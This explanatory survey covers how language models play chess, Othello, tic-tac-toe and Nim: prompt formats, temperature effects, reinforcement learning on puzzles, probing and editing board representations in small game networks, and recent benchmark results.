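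But the appendix is about GPT-4, which made illegal moves in about a third of Acher's games. A lack of good data therefore can't explain why GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Either chat training damaged what GPT-4 had learned from the games it was trained on, or the chat format prevented it from using that knowledge.

### What a change of format can recover

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* examines the format more closely. The experimenters took several thousand games, cut each off at a random point and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the next move. Some prompts gave the record as one block of text, while others split it into alternating user and model messages, as in an ordinary chat.

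Among the prompts that nearly always produced a properly written move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Repeating the task at the end of the message helped a lot, but adding three sample answers made the model much worse. One of those samples was "aRxd3#", which is not valid notation (it should be Raxd3#), so the mistake may have caused the harm, rather than the use of examples.

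The experimenters then trained a separate copy of the model on good moves in each format. This removed most of the differences between prompts that gave the record in one block. The copies trained on alternating messages stayed clearly worse, although the games contained the same information. None of the copies played legally as often as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which in this test made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

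A tester who had tried only alternating messages, even after training the model further, would thus have underestimated the model's ability. The format may also have lowered the *ChessArena* scores of models given only the moves, because they received one move per message. Some of them might have tracked the game better from an unbroken record.

In a second post, also from November 2024, Dynomight tried to make a chat model behave more like a completion model. According to Willison, the two changes that helped GPT-4o most were giving it three examples of a game record with a correct answer and having it repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In one test game, saved on Lichess, GPT-4o played White with both changes and beat the older model.

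On the public leaderboard described earlier, GPT-4o ranks below random play, even though it has access to both the board and the moves. Dynomight's prompt did not need to supply new facts about the position, and three short examples could not have taught a model to play chess at club level, so GPT-4o must already have learned most of what it needed.

The reason repeating the game helped is less clear. Copying the moves may help because the model's next move then continues an unbroken record in its own reply, much like the PGN files in its training data. It may also help by giving the model more tokens in which to compute the position. A useful control would have the model copy an unrelated text of the same length. If its play improved just as much, the extra computation would be the likelier cause.

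Dynomight's success does not show that every chat model has a similar hidden ability. The open models had shown no sign of one, and Willison wrote in 2024 that no model from outside OpenAI had any talent for chess. That is no longer true, because Google's Gemini models achieved strong results in 2026. But those are reasoning models that are shown the board, so their results do not indicate what the weak models of 2024 might have done with a better prompt.

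### Playing better than the training games

A model trained to predict human moves can play better than the humans it learned from. Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu, Naomi Saphra and colleagues showed this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small transformers on Lichess games by players rated no higher than a set limit, then measured the models' strength against Stockfish. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached ratings of about 1500.

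The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. If q is the probability the model gives a move, the program plays that move with a probability proportional to:

`q^(1/T)`

At a temperature T of 1, the program follows the model's probabilities exactly. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest move more strongly.

Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. Lowering the temperature is like taking a vote among many weak players whose errors tend to cancel out.

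A vote can't correct an error that most of the players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 was not clearly stronger than they were, which Zhang, Zhu, Saphra and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in those games. Acher found a similar effect of temperature in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was rated 1742 at a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, and 1519 at 0.8.

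Further training a general language model on chess can also produce decent play. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model called ChessLLM on complete games and reported a rating of 1788 against Stockfish. That is typical of a good club player and close to Acher's estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, although they call it a professional level.

### Where reinforcement learning stalled

In the 2025 paper *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train open models with at most eight billion parameters on Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle came with a FEN and a list of legal moves. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle, a program scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

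One version of the training rewarded only the correct move. Another used a chess network to rate the quality of every move, so decent but imperfect answers received partial credit. The graded scores often worked better, but with either kind of reward the models levelled off at solving about 25% to 30% of puzzles, far below expert players. Training them first on examples of chess reasoning did not remove this limit.

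Hwang and colleagues found evidence that the models had gained too little understanding of chess from their original training, and doubt that reinforcement learning alone can supply it. This is plausible because reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that a model already produces sometimes, so it can do little if those answers are rare or accidental. It also fits the difference between GPT-4o, which improved greatly with a new prompt, and the open models, which had probably learned much less chess.

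o3, a much larger reasoning model from the same year, could play whole games respectably without being given a list of legal moves, so the result does not set a limit for language models in general.

### A language model joined to a chess network

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues released QUEEN, which plays much better because its language model has access to a network that already plays chess. They built QUEEN to explain its moves as well as choose them.

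The chess network, which comes from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, has 240 million parameters and represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. It plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching through future moves. The language model, SmolLM3, has about three billion parameters and little or no special training in chess. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted new layers between the language model's existing ones. These layers let the language model draw on the chess network's activations whenever it writes a token.

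At first they trained only these connecting layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. The model began by naming the pieces on the current board, then listed legal moves and captures, and finally answered the same kinds of questions about positions up to eight moves later. On unseen questions it was more than 99.9% accurate about where pieces stood and 96% accurate about moves and attacks in future positions.

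Bhaskar and colleagues next trained QUEEN on 8,402 explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave it a rating of 1782. They then trained it for seven more rounds. In each round, QUEEN suggested three moves in a position and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model combined these analyses into one explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to discard explanations whose main line was no better than QUEEN's earlier answer, then trained QUEEN on the rest. After the seventh round, its rating was 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess.

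A version built without the chess network, to test how much the network contributed, played much worse. It received a text list of every piece and its square, which holds the same information as a FEN, and went through the same question training. It then received GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations too. Its rating was 514, compared with 1782 for the full model at that stage. Its first move avoided a serious mistake in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full model.

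The rating of 514 is probably the bottom of the scale, since Bhaskar and colleagues give the same rating to another model that lost all 32 of its games. When they removed the question training but kept the chess network, the rating was also 514 and the puzzle score fell to 1.3%. So the chess network didn't help until the language model had learned to read its activations.

In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from the chess network's preferred one 54% of the time. This is weak evidence of independence, because the choice matters little in such positions, and QUEEN's move was still among the network's top five 85% of the time.

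QUEEN received most of its skill from a separate network that was already a very strong player, so its strength is not evidence of a hidden ability in SmolLM3. Dynomight's prompt, by contrast, gave GPT-4o three examples and had it copy a game it had already received, so the skill must have come from GPT-4o.

The failure of the text-only version also doesn't show that language models need such a network, because Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network only from an early version of QUEEN, and the text-only model might have improved in the later rounds. Their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are better evidence, because both models did well on the same puzzles with the position given only as text.

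## Whether models trained on game records represent the board

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely made an illegal move even after ten random opening moves, which is hard to explain unless it could work out where the pieces stood. Its moves don't show how it did this, and outside researchers can't read its activations because OpenAI has never released the model. Most of the evidence on whether models represent the board internally comes from much smaller networks that researchers trained on records of only one kind of game.

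### Asking a network where a piece is

Testers can learn something about how a network represents the board from its predictions, without examining its internals. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained networks with the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2 on up to 200,000 chess games. The games were in UCI notation, with one token per square name. The researchers tested a network by stopping a game record halfway through a move and checking the most probable next token. For example, they would give it e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 followed by f1, the square of White's bishop. The bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network did not represent the piece as a bishop, and g2 would suggest that it did not represent the white pawn there.

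This question tests knowledge of the rules as well as the board. To test only whether the network knew where the pieces were, Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version on records in which a random 15% of moves began with the piece's letter. They could then end a record with N, for knight, and check whether the network named a knight's square. In 1,000 positions from unseen games, 51 to 100 half-moves after the start, it always named the square of a piece of the right type that could legally move. It did this only when trained on all 200,000 games.

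The same experiment shows that knowing where the pieces are can considerably improve the prediction of chess text, which yosefk doubted. Toshniwal and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity, where a value of 8 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely moves. With only 15,000 training games, adding piece letters to some of the moves cut perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9, even though the test games had no letters. With 200,000 games, it fell only from 7.7 to 7.4, probably because the network had by then learned to track the pieces without help. Training to predict moves can therefore favor learning where the pieces are.

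The networks did worse when their design limited access to earlier moves. A program that stored the board would barely need those moves, so these networks probably work out the position again from the whole record each time. A position worked out this way differs from the persistent board Marcus has in mind, though it could contain the same information.

### Reading the board from activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the board inside a network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip several discs, but the game record gives only the new disc's square.

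Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In unseen games, the most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version. A further version was trained to check whether the network was recalling memorised games. Its training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

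They then tried to read the board with probes, in five steps:

1. Run the network on a game and record its activations after one layer, which gives 512 numbers for each move.
2. Replay the game with an ordinary program to get the true contents of every square.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the 512 numbers whether each square is empty, black or white, without changing the network itself.
4. Test the classifier on examples left out of its training.
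5. Repeat the procedure on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some traces of the moves.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

`probabilities = softmax(W · x)`

Here x is the list of activations, W contains the weights, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of calculation, was wrong on 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

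The extra layer did poorly on the untrained network, which is evidence that the layer was not working out the board itself from a list of moves held in the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave stronger evidence in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and with those labels a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, which can't replay a series of captures, so the network must have worked out the board before the probe read it.

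The change of labels matters because players alternate turns, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. The disc's colour therefore depends on both its label and whose turn it is, in a way that a weighted sum of the two cannot express. The network's labels also let it use the same capture rule for both players. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a probe can fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

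### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They had to repeat the edit at several consecutive layers because later layers partly restored the disc's original colour.

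Nanda and colleagues produced the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer:

`x′ = x + α · p`

The vector p is the direction in which the probe reads "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit.

Both teams scored these edits the same way. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them, plus the legal ones left out. Each illegal move adds two to this count because it takes the place of a legal one.

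Over 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues' edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, so the network's list of legal moves was completely right in at least 94% of cases. In another 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game could reach these positions, so the network could not have memorised moves for them. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

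These results are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board that the probe reads. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the probability of a particular move. In the random-game version, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network trained on expert moves.

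### A chess network that also estimates skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment with chess games played by humans. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games in PGN, with each character as a token. The larger network scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth turn.

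The table compares these networks with Othello-GPT. The Othello figures come from the nonlinear probe and the chess figures from a linear one. The last column shows how the same kind of probe did on an untrained network.

| Network | Parameters | Training games | Legal moves | Squares read correctly | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | 25 million | 20 million | 99.99% | 98.3% | 74.6% |
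| Othello-GPT, championship games | 25 million | 112,000 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 74.6% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | 25 million | 16 million | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers | 50 million | 16 million | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% |

At 99.6% accuracy per square, there is on average about one wrong square in every four boards, so at least 74% of the boards are entirely correct. Walker and Lyons' networks did better, but they received the correct board during training, whereas Karvonen's received only the moves.

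To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal with the piece gone from 40.5% to 92.0%.

That rise alone doesn't show that the edit removed the piece from the network's board, because most of the original failures were moves by that piece, and merely discouraging the network from moving it would also have raised the figure. But the edit also reduced the share of moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%. Since 92.0% were legal on the edited board, at least 6.6% of moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moves to its vacated square. The edit therefore changed the board that the network was using at least some of the time. It also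 blurred the positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

The network also represented player skill. A probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This information helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Subtracting this vector during play cut the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%.

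Adding the vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's network, at least, still had much of its ability after the random moves, though the probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. These results support Carlini's suggestion that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse after an absurd game history because the record looked like weak play.

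### Two games that reach the same position

A network that plays legal moves may still represent the board poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, despite having no information about the board.

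One test checks whether a network treats two games alike when both have reached the same position. It generates 30 continuations of one game and checks whether the network also gives every move in them a probability of at least 1% after the other game. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold. A separate test checks whether the network distinguishes different positions, by looking for continuations that it allows in one and that are illegal in the other.

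The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same-position test 98% of the time and did almost perfectly on the test of distinguishing different positions. The version trained on championship games scored 0% on the same-position test and found 27% of the continuations that should have distinguished two positions.

The 0% overstates the problem, because whether a move passes the 1% threshold depends on playing style as well as legality. A legal move may be so bad that hardly anyone plays it in championship games. A network like Karvonen's might also give a weak move a higher probability when the earlier moves look like those of weak players, so it could fail this test even if it represents both positions identically and without error.

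Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves, and the results are harder to explain away. The version trained on championship games completed valid games when no moves were replaced, but only 66% of its games were valid when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced at random, and 5% when the chance was 10%. For the version trained on random games, at least 96% of games stayed valid at every replacement rate they tried, up to 50%.

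The two versions differ in the amount of training data as well as the type, since the random-game version was trained on about 180 times as many games. Karvonen suspected that the small set of human games was the problem and used 16 million games partly for that reason. The high probe accuracy in chess supports this suspicion, although Karvonen did not run Vafa and colleagues' test.

Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network found the shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection with 91% accuracy. But when they replaced 10% of the network's turns with other valid ones, fewer than one route in ten remained valid. A probe can therefore succeed on familiar sequences even if the network soon makes errors on unfamiliar ones.

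### One rule or many

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager) argues that OthelloGPT works out the board with many local rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives an example in which one neuron responds to a move that traps a line of discs by changing their colour in the network's representation of the board. A programmer would instead write one general procedure for captures and apply it everywhere on the board.

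The network's collection of rules produces a representation of the board that a linear probe can read almost perfectly and that affects the network's moves. This counts against the view of some critics that such a collection is evidence that the network has no real world model. The rules do give reason to expect failures in unusual positions, where the right rule may be missing or several may conflict.

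Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the layer at which the network first had all 64 squares right and the layer at which it first had all the legal moves right. In the second half of a game, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer. By then most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. The network still uses its representation of the board in the second half of games, since editing it then reduced the average error count from 1.99 to 0.11.

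Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the random-game version gives to illegal moves. It was low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because they counted only the most probable move. A program that samples moves from the network's probabilities will play illegal moves much more often than one that always picks the most probable move, especially near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board became less accurate near the end.

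Probes could also tell legal from illegal moves in these activations, and could distinguish three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and moving out of turn. This suggests that the network can represent a move as illegal and still give it some probability. Cao and colleagues did not edit these representations, so it isn't clear whether the network uses them to choose moves.

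### Games designed to force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for positions in which chess networks would make illegal moves. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on six collections of human, engine or random games. The main opponent they used against the networks is a program that plays White and has access to the network's probabilities. On every turn, it tries each legal move and chooses the one that makes an illegal reply most likely.

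Every network broke the rules after some legal sequence of moves, so none was sound. The one trained in the ordinary way on 16 million Lichess games made legal moves 99.85% of the time in normal games, but the opponent forced an error in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random half-moves. A network trained on 10 million random games was just as reliable in normal tests but failed in 97% of games against the opponent. About half of those failures were false predictions that the game had ended, an error similar to the "1-0" that spoiled many of Acher's games.

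Soundness is a very strict standard, since a single illegal reply in any legal position fails it. These results refute the 2023 claim that a model had "fully internalized" the rules, if that claim is meant to cover networks like these. They are weaker evidence about whether a network represents the board at all, because the opponent could also exploit errors in applying the rules to a correctly represented board. Many of the illegal moves were by pieces that had no legal move, for instance because they were blocked or could not stop a check.

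Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 half-moves, the maximum in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these networks lack an abstract representation of the board that would work for games of any length. A simpler possible cause is that networks with GPT-2's design learn a separate code for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the codes for positions beyond the longest game. A network that otherwise represented the board well could therefore become unreliable at the same point.

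More surprisingly, they conclude that in most of the networks, the board a probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next move. An opponent designed to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was poor at forcing illegal moves. The directions in activation space that most affected the probe were also nearly at right angles to those that most affected the choice of token.

Balogh and Jelasity then compared the illegal moves with the board read by the probe. In the Lichess network, only 19% of the illegal moves forced by the opponent that attacked the probe would have been legal on that board. The rest broke the rules on both the real board and the probe's. (One sentence in their paper describes this figure as the share of moves that were *also* illegal on the probe's board. The caption gives the opposite meaning, which is the only one that fits their conclusion.)

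But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the network's last layer, where activations serve only to choose the next token. If the network uses the board to work out which moves are legal, it must do so earlier. Karvonen's edits to the eight-layer chess network fit this explanation. When Karvonen removed a piece at the fifth layer alone, 85.5% of the moves were legal on the edited board. The same edit at the last layer gave 42.5%, close to the 41.0% with no edit. A study confined to the last layer would have missed the board's effect on the moves, and Balogh and Jelasity did not edit activations at any layer.

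This objection does not apply to one of their results. They trained some networks to report the board from the last layer as well as predict moves. In normal games, the Lichess version of these networks reported almost every square correctly, but the main opponent still forced them into an error in about 35% of games. Only 2% of the illegal moves forced by the attack on the probe were legal on the board the network reported. A network can calculate an almost perfect board and still break the rules, because it does not fully use that board when choosing a move.

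### From small networks to chatbots

The chess and Othello networks that these researchers probed are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the models behind leading chatbots, and most were trained only on game records. Training on a single game pushes a network to use its capacity to represent the board. A chatbot has far more capacity, but chess is a tiny part of its training text, so it may have learned a better representation of the board, a worse one or none at all.

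In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which were designed for general text. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their internal features for it were similar, so the original result is unlikely to be peculiar to one small network. The study doesn't show that a chatbot represents a board before it is trained on a game.

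Vafa and colleagues tested general chat models using only their answers to puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, even though it could reason in writing before each answer. The test was strict, because one inconsistent answer out of five counted as a failure. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current reasoning models might do much better.

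Reasoning models may rely on a board they write out in their reasoning instead of a complete internal one. A researcher could test this by changing one piece on the written board and seeing whether the model's next move changes as the rules require. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more errors when Liu and colleagues gave it a false FEN (a text record of the position), which suggests that its move would change. Outside researchers could run the test on any model whose written reasoning they can edit, even without access to its activations.

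### What would settle whether a model has a board

A 2025 economics review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, finds no consensus on how to test for a world model and notes that different tests can give different answers. Othello-GPT is one example. The version trained on championship games does far better than an untrained network on Li and colleagues' probe but completely fails Vafa and colleagues' test.

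The question is difficult partly because "having a board" can mean at least three things: the activations contain the position, the network uses this information to choose moves, or it does so reliably in every legal position. The random-game version of Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess networks meet the first two standards, which is more than yosefk expected from training on move prediction. None of Balogh and Jelasity's networks meets the third, the one closest to what Marcus means by a stable world model.

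For a chatbot, the most informative experiment would use an open model that plays legal chess from a game record without written working. It would combine several tests that researchers have so far mostly run on different networks:

- Read the board at every layer, in positions reached by random moves as well as in normal games. Report the share of boards that are entirely correct, since a probe can score well per square just by recognising empty ones.
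- Remove or add a piece by editing the middle layers, and count the moves that are legal only on the edited board. A rise in those moves can't come from merely discouraging the network from moving one piece.
- Reach the same position by different move orders, with players of similar apparent skill, and check whether the same moves count as legal. A low probability for a bad but legal move should not count as a failure.
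- Collect the model's illegal moves and check each against the board in its activations, to see whether the model lost track of the position or misapplied the rules to it.

A model that plays well may represent the board even if a probe doesn't find it, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong property, as Li and colleagues did with their linear probes. If a probe does find a board, but editing it at every layer doesn't change the model's moves as expected, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use it. If the edits work even after random openings, it is hard to argue that the model only imitates familiar sequences of moves, even if it still makes illegal ones.

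## Tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four

One reason a language model can make an illegal chess move is that it has lost track of the game. Simpler games nearly remove this problem, because a prompt can show all nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board on every turn, and a position in Nim is only a few numbers. A model may still misread the position, but if it loses, the most likely cause is how it chose its moves. These games also have known solutions, so a program can check whether a particular move was a mistake.

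### Minimax and the double threat

The standard way to solve such a game is minimax, which assumes that both players will always choose their best move. It gives each finished game a value, here +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. It then works backwards from the finished games:

- If X is to move, a position is worth as much as the highest-valued position X can reach from it.
- If O is to move, it is worth as much as the lowest-valued position O can reach.

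In the position below, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre and O is to move. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
X  2  3
4  O  6
7  8  X
```

If O takes corner 3, O threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7, so X has to take 7. But X then holds three corners and can win at either 4 or 8. O can block only one, so this double threat, often called a fork, wins the game for X.

If O takes edge 2 instead, it threatens 2-5-8 and X has to block at 8. X then threatens to win at 7, so O blocks there. Each block creates a new threat until X takes 3, O takes 6 and X takes 4, which fills the board and ends the game in a draw. The two free corners are therefore worth +1 and the four edges 0, so minimax picks an edge for O, while a player who follows the usual advice to prefer corners loses.

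Tic-tac-toe is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, count 5,478 legal positions, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve the game almost instantly.

### Losing to people and to each other

In GTBench, a 2024 test with ten games, language models did badly at games without chance or hidden information but were competitive at games with chance, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In May 2024, Somani reported winning every game of tic-tac-toe against GPT-4o and Claude Opus, though both models seemed to understand the rules.

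OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes* that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the model, conceded that it still made errors at tic-tac-toe. Gary Marcus replied that such an unreliable model was unlikely to reach much higher levels of reasoning by running for longer.

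Many models were still making such errors in 2025. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, play each other. A full round of 190 tic-tac-toe games took an average of 1,343 moves, or about seven per game. Two perfect players always draw after nine moves, and the quickest win takes five, so at least 92 of the 190 games must have ended before the board was full.

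*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of move cause trouble, using 412 questions that each ask for the best next move. About a quarter use ordinary tic-tac-toe. The rest use three variants: one on two joined boards, one on the corners of two joined cubes, where four stones on the same plane win, and one on a five-by-five grid, where four stones in a small square win. In every question, the right answer wins at once, blocks an immediate loss or creates a fork.

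OpenAI's o3-mini answered 80% of the ordinary tic-tac-toe questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 89%. On the cube questions, they scored 52% and 59%. Both models had scored about 80% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and 97% on an easier set of mathematics problems.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that models which excel at hard mathematics often fail at games people find trivial. That contrast depends partly on the game. The open models they tested scored, on average, almost nine points higher on ordinary tic-tac-toe than on AIME. The cube game lowered the overall result, and it is less clear that people find that game trivial. The scoring is also stricter than minimax, because a move that wins more slowly than the listed answer counts as wrong. Still, a careful adult would get nearly all of the ordinary tic-tac-toe questions right, while o3-mini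 missed one in five.

### Tic-tac-toe and Nim in 2026

The best models have since improved a great deal. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) built a test called PlyBench and ran nine models on it, nearly all at high reasoning effort. At tic-tac-toe and Nim, each model played 100 games against a perfect minimax player, moving first in half of them.

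PlyBench's version of Nim starts with four piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. On each turn, a player takes any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The winning method is to write the pile sizes in binary:

```
1 = 001
3 = 011
5 = 101
7 = 111
```

If every column contains an even number of 1s, as here, the player to move loses against perfect play. Any move leaves at least one column with an odd number of 1s, and the opponent can always make them all even again. If the first player removes the whole pile of 7, for example, the second player cuts the pile of 5 to 2, which leaves 1, 3 and 2. A separate rule applies once no pile has more than one stone. The second player can always win, so a model that played perfectly would win the 50 games in which it moved second.

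In the table, a best move is one that minimax could have chosen. Positions where every legal move was equally good do not count. The third column includes a few games that a model forfeited by making an illegal or unreadable move.

| Model | Best moves at tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe games lost, of 100 | Winnable Nim games won, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 24 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 20 | 47 |
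| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 10 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 9 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 4 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 1 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0 | 50 |

The best language models can now play tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games against a perfect opponent, and GPT-5.4 drew 96. Small, cheap models, which many people use without knowing it, still have some trouble with the game. So does GLM-5.2, one of the three models that Rada and Lisý class as frontier models. They call it near-optimal, but it lost as many games as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they put in their lowest group.

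Most of the models did better at Nim than at tic-tac-toe, though few people know how to play Nim perfectly. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the fact that a short calculation solves Nim, while tic-tac-toe requires a player to find lines, blocks and forks. People usually find Nim harder, so a model that fails at a game people find easy will not necessarily fail at one they find harder.

Unusual positions may also cause errors. GPT-OSS 120B, which could see the whole board, forfeited 8 games against the perfect player but 23 against a program that sometimes makes mistakes. Rada and Lisý suggest that those mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. yosefk made the same point about strange chess moves.

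Longer reasoning clearly helps at tic-tac-toe, though Marcus doubted it would achieve much. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 76% of the time at low reasoning effort, 89% at medium and 92% at high. The gains take many tokens. At high effort, GPT-5 nano wrote about 7,200 tokens per move, more than the number of positions in the game, and still lost nearly a quarter of its games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes and wrote fewer than 900 tokens per move.

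A model can also improve by keeping notes. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano, at medium effort, review each finished game move by move and condense the lessons into about twenty general rules, which they added to its prompt. After 100 practice games, it drew 87% of games against the perfect player. A simpler system that stored past moves with only the game's result reached 82%. Some of the model's errors therefore came from not applying strategy that it could state itself.

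### The same game in disguise

Tic-tac-toe is so common in books and online that a model might play it from memory. To test this, Rada and Lisý changed the description of the game without changing the game itself. Their simplest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. Another used the fact that the numbers 1 to 9 fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15:

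```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

The players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The model is given only the numbers, but each one corresponds to a square in tic-tac-toe. In this version of the position at the start of this section, X holds 2 and 8 and O holds 5. If O takes 6, X has to take 4 to stop O from completing 6 + 5 + 4. X can then win with either 9 or 3.

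A third version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The last version uses the numbers 1 to 9 again, but describes the game as crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The table gives the percentage of best moves for six of the nine models.

| Model | Ordinary | New symbols | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
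| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
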